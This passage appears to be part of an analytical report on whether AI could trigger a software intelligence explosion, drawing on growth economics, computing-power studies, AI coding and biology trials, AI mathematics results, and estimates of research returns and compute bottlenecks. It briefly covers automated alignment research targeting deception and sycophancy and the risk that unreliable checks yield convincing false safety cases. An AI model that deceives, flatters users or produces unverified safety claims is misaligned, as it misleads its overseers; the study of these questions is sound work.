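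The table shows how much the choice matters in the first year after research effort rises a hundredfold, if productivity was growing 1.5% a year before the rise. All three rows have an r of one third and would fit the American record equally well.

| λ | β | Progress in the first year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

Telling these cases apart requires a sharp change in research effort while technology stays about the same. The expulsion of scientists from Germany was such a change, but it affected the research workforce in a few fields, and by far less than a hundredfold.

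It is also hard to isolate the effect of research, because schooling spread, markets grew and computers became cheaper over the same period. If these changes contributed half a percentage point of the 1.5% annual growth, research contributed only 1 point, and r would be 0.23 instead of 0.35.

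## Computing power and scientific progress

Computing power, measured in operations per second, has grown far more than any other cognitive resource. American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the US weather agency's computing power grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

### What ten times the computing power buys

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how the growth in computing power affected performance in five fields. They measured computing power in chess by the positions a program examined per second, and in Go by the operations it performed per second. For weather forecasting they used the capacity of the supercomputers at the weather agency NOAA, and for oil exploration the capacity of those at BP. For protein folding, which means predicting the shape a protein's chain folds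 into, they counted the total computation each prediction system used.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Variation explained, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather | error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | 0.33°F less | 94% | 37% |
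| Protein folding | match with the real shape, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement, based on the "variation explained" column and similar figures for longer weather forecasts. But these percentages only measure how closely performance and computing power rose together. Algorithms got better over the same years, so the percentages include much of the improvement that came from programmers' work. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that computing's share implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to use the computing power.

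The last column comes from a stricter test of whether bigger jumps in computing power came with bigger jumps in performance. Apart from protein folding, where there were only four jumps to compare, the link is much weaker. Thompson and colleagues point out that programmers may need time to exploit new hardware, which this test does not allow for. They also cite a chess experiment that suggests better programming can replace an enormous amount of computing. In it, a modern program running on a single ordinary computer from 1994 would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, reached that level only some years later.

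Still, extra computing almost certainly helps. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, it takes a forecast that must normally finish in one hour and lets it run for two, to see what a computer twice as fast could produce.

The oil figures are the least reliable because they come from one company, but they show how harder problems can offset the gains from computing. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that added about 10 points a year to its drilling success rate. Meanwhile, the easy sites were running out, which lowered the rate by about 14 points a year.

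### A worked case: weather forecasts

For three-day forecasts, the estimate of Thompson and colleagues comes to:

error in °F = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing power)

Computing power is measured in gigaflops, or billions of operations per second. With one gigaflops, the average error is 5°F. With a thousand it is 4°F, and with a million it is 3°F. The first degree of improvement took 999 extra gigaflops, the second took 999,000, and a third would take 999 million.

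The formula fits the record fairly well. NOAA's average error fell by 2.8°F between 1972 and 2017, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. Its computing power grew by about 48% a year over those 45 years, or roughly 50-millionfold in total. According to the formula, that growth should have cut the error by 2.5°F. At that pace, each further degree takes about 18 years. If computers had improved by only 3% a year, each degree would take more than two centuries.

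The computation required grows so steeply because each refinement multiplies the work. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions requires eight times the computation. In a game with ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million.

All five fields show steady gains from exponentially growing computing power, although this pattern partly depends on how performance is measured. In chess, the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. Ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, which roughly quadruples the ratio of a player's score to the opponent's. The elasticity for chess is therefore about 0.6 when performance is measured by that ratio, but 0.05 when it is measured by Elo rating, as Thompson and colleagues do. The weather figures don't have this ambiguity,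 because people who rely on forecasts, such as farmers worried about frost, care about degrees.

These numbers also measure how much computing improves performance on a task, and a faster machine can produce a better forecast without any new idea. To learn whether computing has sped up innovation, we have to look at technology as a whole.

### Seven trillion times cheaper

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares machines from mechanical calculators to modern desktops with a clerk adding and multiplying by hand. Until the Second World War, calculating machines improved by about 3% a year, probably not much faster than the rest of the economy. Progress then sped up, with the cost of a computation halving about every 22 months between 1945 and 1980 and about every 13 months between 1980 and 2006. By 2006, a computation cost about one seven-trillionth of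 what it had cost by hand in 1850.

Productivity in the United States grew more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1930s, despite the growth in computing power. Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a teaching text, dates the main post-war slowdown to about 1973, two years after the first microprocessor, and says it lasted two decades. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox.

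This is partly because computers were a small share of the economy. If income from computers is 1% of national income and businesses increase their stock of computers by 25% in a year, output rises by only about 0.25%.

Another part of the explanation is that organisations change slowly. The economic historian Paul David compared computers to electric motors, which did little for factories until owners rebuilt the factories around them. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that each dollar a firm spends on computer hardware is associated with about ten dollars of added market value. The most likely reason is that successful firms also invest heavily in software, training and new ways of working.

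Statisticians may also have missed some of the gains. Relative to other prices, the price of computers halved about every three years between 1969 and 2004 by the official index, while the price of computing power halved about every 16 months by Nordhaus's measure. Some of the gap arises because computers also contain parts, such as disk drives, that got cheaper more slowly. But mismeasurement explains a slowdown only if it got worse, and its possible effect is limited because computers make up a small share of the economy.

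Productivity growth did pick up in the United States between about 1995 and 2005, and reviews of the evidence give information technology much of the credit, which supports the idea that the benefits had merely been late. Then growth slowed again. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's series to 2022 to see whether computing explained the slowdown. They found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly until around 2015, when the decline slowed, a decade after productivity growth did. They conclude that the obstacle to productivity growth is the investment and reorganisation needed to use computing power, rather than computing power itself. Other economists, including Robert Gordon, think that digital inventions matter less than electricity or the car did.

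These explanations have different implications for takeoff. If slow reorganisation was the main problem, an AI company that automates its own research might avoid much of it, because its work already consists largely of software. If research ran into obstacles that computing could not remove, the company might face the same ones.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested for signs that computing was about to make growth accelerate. The model behind the tests assumes that computers and software can replace workers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. As this capital improves by a constant 10% a year, it does more and more of the work, and growth accelerates because labour no longer limits it. This can happen in the model even if research does not speed up.

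If the economy were approaching the singularity, productivity growth should be rising and capital should be taking a growing share of income. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson noted that four of the six predictions in an early draft of Nordhaus's paper had the wrong sign.

The table lists the main results, as summarized in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, alongside newer data from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. *Tracking the economic singularity* updates several of the tests every month.

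| Indicator | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | slowing | neutral |
| Capital's share of income | rising, but about a century from 100% | strong evidence |
| Information technology's share of capital | rising, but over a century from dominance | mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
| Capital relative to output | slowly falling | not tracked |
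| Wage growth | slowing | not tracked |

Of the twelve indicators the Stanford lab tracks, it rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. It sees nothing decisive so far. Even the two strong ratings are less striking than they sound, because the lab compares recent values with the 2010 level, and both indicators earned their rating just by continuing to rise at their old pace.

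The tests are better at detecting a transformation than at predicting one. Stanford deliberately tracks direct economic effects, which would appear late. A software intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies while national productivity, wages and capital shares looked normal. One participant in the forum discussion accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity, and would have put the chance of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below half based on economic arguments of this kind alone. That seems a fair reading of data that cover the whole economy and mostly predate capable AI.

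### What AlphaFold needed besides computing

Computing power seems to have brought its most sudden gains in protein folding. Biologists want to know a protein's shape because it largely determines what the protein does. A protein of moderate size might have 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations, so no computer could try them all. Research teams regularly compete to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out by experiment. Within about six years, the best score rose from 65 to 92 out of 100. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, scored the 92.

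AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories had been adding measured protein structures since 1971. When the system was trained, the archive held well over 100,000 structures, many of which had taken months of laboratory work to determine. The system also used huge databases of protein sequences from many species. If two distant parts of a protein chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, and DeepMind designed a new kind of neural network that could use such clues. Training this network would have been impractical on the computers of the 1990s, and there was also far less data to train it on.

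Thompson and colleagues attribute 87% of the variation in scores to computing power, but they had usable figures for only five systems, two of them versions of AlphaFold. In a cleaner test, described in their appendix, researchers at Rosetta@home, a project that borrows idle home computers, gave the same method more and more computing power. On the hardest proteins, ten times the power raised the score by only 0.3 points out of 100 according to the regression, or by 3% according to the accompanying text.

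Even if the larger figure is right and means 3 points, going from 65 to 92 this way would have taken a billionfold increase in computing. The five systems differ in computing power by a factor of about 100,000. Rosetta's method may benefit unusually little from extra computing, but new algorithms and data very likely account for most of the improvement. Few other sciences have an archive like the Protein Data Bank, and more chips would not create one without more experiments.

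### Why didn't technology accelerate?

Computing became trillions of times cheaper, but the growth of technology did not speed up. Sceptics of a fast takeoff can infer that more thinking power, at least of this kind, does not make innovation much faster. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected exponential progress in computing to transform the economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that US growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024, one at the start of the housing bubble and the other during the recovery from the pandemic.

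The usual reply is that computers helped researchers but could not replace them. This also applies to Aghion and colleagues' supercomputer example. Suppose calculation made up a fifth of research work in 1945 and could not substitute for the rest. Making it instant and free would have sped up research by 25% at most. Spread over 60 years, that adds about 0.4 percentage points to the annual growth of research effort, which was already 4.3%, and the difference would be too small to notice in the productivity statistics.

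The reply can therefore explain the missing acceleration, which makes the sceptical inference much weaker. But it could be used to explain away almost any disappointing result, since there is nearly always some task left for people to do. It also understates the effect of computers, which made new kinds of research possible, such as simulating the climate or designing chips with billions of transistors.

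The two views make different predictions about research that needs hardly any people. If human work was the bottleneck and tasks cannot replace one another, automating half of the work at most doubles the speed of research, but going from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. Most of the speedup therefore comes from automating the last few percent of the work. If sceptics are right that harder problems or scarce equipment limit progress, automating even that last part will make little difference.

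The best test would therefore be a field where AI systems do nearly all the research while the laboratories and chips (including, in AI research, the chips used for experiments) grow no faster than before. If progress rose far above its old trend and stayed there through several doublings, that would be strong evidence that people had been the bottleneck. If progress stayed near the trend, it could no longer be explained by saying that computers only assisted. Evidence from a field where people still do half the work can't settle the question, because a modest speedup there is compatible with both views.

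## Trials and field studies of AI in research work

People still do part of the work in nearly every field where researchers have tested AI, but studies already show where AI increases research output and where the gains are lost. The field with the most evidence is software, and much of AI research consists of writing software.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models at the time. They expected AI to cut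 their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

Those models are long out of date, and so is the slowdown measured with them. But experienced people also misjudged whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work. That result is more lasting, and it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

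| Developers | Period | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later results are consistent with AI having no effect. The true saving is probably larger than the table suggests, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were dropping out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could hardly say how long any one task had taken.

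METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. AI seems to have gone from slowing these developers down to speeding them up within about a year, but nobody has measured the speedup well. A trial like this needs people willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as the tools improve.

METR also tried a cheaper method in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Based on these estimates, work with the agent went about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is much smaller, because people give an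 agent the tasks that suit it, including some they would otherwise have skipped, and the rest of their work goes no faster.

### From code to finished software

Field studies cover far more people than trials do and track more stages of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up an AI tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

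Much less of the gain reached users. According to an MIT Sloan summary, the developers with AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the loss to the steps that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means the two can barely replace each other. With that value, the formula for research with fixed equipment implies that even unlimited coding would raise releases by only about a third, barely more than the 30% gained from 180% more coding. This calculation treats human effort as the fixed input and sets the weights to match that 30% gain. The limit would rise as soon as AI took over more of the reviewing, testing and deciding what to build.

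The gap between 180% and 30% may exaggerate the loss. Agents may save their work more often and in smaller pieces, which would make commits overstate the increase in code. Each release may also contain more improvements than before. Total usage is an even worse guide to research, because people have limited time for apps, however many good ones there are.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) found that the number of code changes engineers wrote at one firm doubled. The firm had a "2x mandate", and employees who have to double a number can often do so by splitting their work into smaller changes. But more changes need more reviewing even if each is small, so it is easy to believe that reviewers couldn't keep up.

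The average effect across all programmers is much smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, used a program that detects AI-written code to examine more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly output by only 3.6%. This average includes developers who hardly used AI, so it does not contradict the larger effects on those who adopted the newest agents. It does show that AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much it raises output, since AI may write code that a person would otherwise have written.

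### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work also involves steps away from a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to attempt laboratory tasks either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Both groups were novices, averaging less than 5 points out of 30 on a scale of laboratory experience.

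About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks. That is roughly four people against five, too few for the trial to have had much chance of detecting a difference in completion rates. The AI group did better at some steps, such as growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but chance could explain that too. A moderate benefit from those models is quite possible, but a dramatic one is unlikely. No similar trial has yet tested the models of 2026.

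Novices gain much more from AI when the biology is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to expert level or beyond it. The contrast suggests that knowing the answer is only part of laboratory work, which limits AI's help more in technology in general than in AI software. Both studies tested whether beginners could do what experts already can, and neither asked participants to discover anything new.

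### Agents that do the research themselves

A more direct test is to give an AI agent a research question and let it work alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results.

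The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two questions are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But they knew the problem better than any outside reviewer could, so they would have been well placed to recognize a real answer.

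A month later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reported much better results on a different kind of question. Its agents looked for ways to train a model out of ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks for measuring these behaviours already existed. The best methods greatly reduced the bad behaviour while mostly preserving the model's general ability. They were also effective on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

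Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the people had to propose a method in one attempt, while the agents could work to raise a score. Companies would use agents this way, however, so it is a fair test of what automation can do when a score exists. It doesn't show that the agents have better ideas than people who can also run experiments and revise their methods.

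The agents in this study had a numerical measure of their progress on the question, while those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as progress.

### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, which makes every logical step explicit. AI's most impressive recent research results have also been in mathematics.

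*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the clearest figures on costs. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 problems from the many hundreds posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. All 68 were still open in August 2026, and Bloom considered them both important and difficult. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to write their proofs in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, in attempts that cost $218 and $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

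Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, in varying set-ups. Total spending rose about elevenfold, from about $20,000 to over $220,000, while the number of solved problems rose from two to five. This implies an elasticity of solved problems with respect to spending of about 0.4, although the figure is rough because the set-ups changed.

Astra solved two of the problems on all ten attempts and another three on four attempts out of ten. It failed all 172 attempts at the other 63. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the successes would have been spread far more evenly across the problems. Running more copies of one system helps with problems near the edge of its ability but does little for those beyond it.

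Better models then quickly extended what AI could solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single OpenAI release.

That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 sets of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to results it thought worth publishing. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

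Figures like that can make discovery look cheaper than it is. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, put the cost of finding ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. Epoch's five solved problems cost over $44,000 each, because its total includes all the failures. Epoch's requirement of Lean proofs and its choice of problems explain some of the difference, but any estimate of research costs has to include failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve.

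Most of the October results have still not been fully checked. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised 14 others. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

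Even if a quarter of the 372 sets of results turned out to be wrong, about 280 would remain, an extraordinary output for one model. But some of them may answer questions that no mathematician had raised. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specialized that the model had probably come up with them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point.

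Machine checking in Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this is the statement people care about. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

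In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, found with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean code but no version that a person could read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the code within a day of its publication, so the result may well stand. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

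A proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times*, in remarks relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), that one of OpenAI's October results had spared him some technical difficulties, though he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. But mathematicians usually get their next ideas from understanding why a result is true. If they can't understand the proof, solving the problem adds less to later research than it once would have, unless AI systems can build on such proofs themselves.

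### Why cheap checking matters

AI has helped most where a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and the cost of checking explains much of this. Suppose an AI system produces candidate answers for $100 each and one in ten is right. If a computer can check them for free, a right answer costs $1,000. If an expert has to spend $3,000 worth of time on each candidate, a right answer costs $31,000. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper, the cost of a right answer falls to $100 in the first case but only to $30,100 in the second, where further price cuts could save at most another $100. A more accurate system would help in both cases because it would produce fewer wrong candidates to check.

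This assumes that the check works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research where the check may fail, such as judging whether a future AI system is safe. If people and AI agents both overlook the same kind of error, more research can produce a more convincing case for a false conclusion.

Ease of checking probably also affects how good the models are. AI companies train them on large numbers of problems that a computer can mark, so the models get the most training in mathematics and programming. Ease of checking explains the biology results less well. A novice with a chatbot has no easy way to check an answer about genetics, yet AI raised novices' accuracy on such questions, presumably because the models were better at answering them than the novices were.

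If AI is most useful where data or ways to check results are plentiful, researchers may crowd into those areas. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5% narrower and 22% less engagement by scientists with one another's work.

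The gains for individuals may partly reflect who adopts AI, since productive scientists with large teams and good data can adopt it more easily. Most of the papers also predate today's language models, and the "AI" in them is mainly older machine learning. But the narrowing suggests how AI could help individual researchers more than it helps science as a whole. If many researchers use similar tools on the same datasets, they duplicate more of each other's work, which corresponds to a lower λ in growth models.

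### From a faster task to a faster field

A trial compares the same kind of task with and without AI, over hours or days. The problems stay equally hard during that time, so a trial can measure how much AI adds to research effort but not how quickly new ideas get harder to find. It therefore cannot measure r, however many people take part.

If the 18% time saving among METR's returning developers were exact and applied to all the work in a field, each researcher would get through 22% more work in the same time. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 1.2, the field would at first advance about 13% faster. In Jones's model, that boost then fades and leaves technology about 10% ahead of where it would otherwise have been, unless AI keeps adding to research effort, and a single trial can't show whether it will.

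Short tasks also come with the question already chosen. In real research, people spend years finding out which questions are worth asking, and a wrong choice can waste more time than fast coding saves. Kirgis and colleagues observed failures even though their agents did not have to choose the question.

A field could also speed up by more than any of its individual tasks, because one good result may lead to others. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. A trial that counted only the first solution would have missed most of its value.

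Mathematics may be the first field in which outsiders can observe both effects. The 17 Erdős problems solved by October were presumably among the easier ones on Bloom's list, so the rest should be harder for the same model. If later models solve them at a steady or rising pace, without a comparable rise in spending on chips, that would be evidence that better AI can more than offset the growing difficulty. Someone would still have to judge whether mathematicians and machines were posing new problems as good as the old ones.

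## Estimates of what research effort buys in AI

Trials of AI tools cannot show how quickly AI research itself gets harder, so economists use data from the field's history. They apply the formula from growth theory, in which r is the growth of technology divided by the growth of research effort. Technology usually means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If a new training method matches last year's best model with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues mention that by 2026, better algorithms had made it 700 times faster to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

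Efficiency and effort both grow so fast that it is easiest to count doublings. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) examined 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, or 1.43 times a year. By the figures Tadepalli uses, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or 1.23 doublings a year. Dividing 1.43 by 1.23 gives an r of about 1.2.

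This would be enough for acceleration if AI did all the research, but the estimate is very uncertain. The doubling time for efficiency could be from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and that range alone allows an r between 0.7 and 2.2. The two growth rates also come from mostly different years.

### From chess programs to language models

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early attempt to do this more carefully in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They estimated an r of 0.83 for chess-playing software, according to Tadepalli's comparison of published figures. At that value, doubling research effort eventually makes the software 78% more efficient, less than the 100% gain required for a self-sustaining loop. The margin of error runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold of 1. Computer chess is also an old, narrow field whose easy improvements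 may have run out long ago.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, including 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Chan and colleagues rely on these estimates when they argue that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion. However, only the 90% interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The widest of the three intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

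Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also drives progress, as Chan and colleagues point out, and engineers who publish nothing. The omission doesn't affect the estimate of r if the uncounted group grew as fast as the counted one, but if it grew faster, effort rose more than the number of authors did, and r is lower than estimated. Most estimates also cover only the first and largest stage of training. Counting improvements in the later stages and in the tools that AI systems use would raise r.

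Averaged over the three subfields, the estimates correspond to a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Specialization could have such an effect, but duplicated work should push λ below 1. It seems more likely that the estimates attribute to researchers some progress that came from something else growing at the same time.

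### The chips that grew alongside

Computing power is the obvious candidate. The amount used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the amount available for testing ideas has also grown rapidly. This matters in two ways for an AI workforce limited to existing chips.

The first is that computing power is itself a research input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and nine tenths for experiments. If chips make up two thirds of research spending and salaries one third, and spending on chips grows 3.7-fold a year, then research effort grows by 1.66 doublings a year instead of 1.23. The r of 1.2 in the opening example then falls to 0.86.

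In a software intelligence explosion, only the part of research effort that salaries pay for would grow. If that part contributes a third, the relevant r is about 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues justify using spending shares this way by assuming that companies spend each dollar where it helps research most. r would return to 0.86 if better software made experiments cheaper as quickly as it multiplied AI researchers.

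The second problem is that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and projected the results to the scale of leading models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that would have helped models of any size. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the best-known example of a scale-dependent change, because it brings only small gains unless a company has a lot of computing power.

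Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean. Suppose a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithm quality and its training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing, because there is too little compute to exploit the better algorithms. Raising compute to 100 as well lifts capability to 10,000. Because both rose together in the past, an observer could easily credit the algorithms with gains that required more chips.

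However, the factor of 2.6 is too pessimistic as a guide to what an AI workforce could achieve. A company with today's chips can already train at very large scale, so it could still use new ideas that need that scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that do more with the same amount, as university laboratories with few chips already do. This is plausible, but no leading company has had to rely on a fixed amount of computing power for long enough to show how well such a search works.

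### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more computing per employee when it gets cheaper relative to salaries, computing and employees are probably easy to substitute for each other.

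In their first calculation, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee when salaries rose by 1% relative to the price of computing. A σ of 2.6 would mean that AI researchers could keep speeding up research without more chips.

Their second calculation assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current model. The best models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each operation became cheaper. This time the estimate of σ was −0.1. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

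Both calculations start from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. They may have bought more computing because it was getting cheaper, or they may have had to spend more because experiments they could not do without were getting more expensive.

The data cannot show which reading is right. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the salaries come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that nine tenths of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments implies a very different ratio, although the two sources may define training differently. An error in the assumed ratio matters little if the true ratio was constant, but a changing ratio would distort both results.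 The second would be distorted more, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

The second calculation's closer fit to the data (it explains 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the first) is no reason to prefer it. It uses training computing to predict research computing per employee, and research computing is assumed to be a third of training computing, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

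Whitfill and Wu checked their results by changing the sample and the prices, and found the same contrast each time. One check matters more than they suggest, because calculating the price of computing differently lowers the first estimate of σ from 2.6 to 0.89. With σ below 1, a shortage of chips would in theory eventually stop the acceleration, but the limit would be distant. If labour and computing have equal weights, unlimited labour could still multiply research effort roughly 300-fold.

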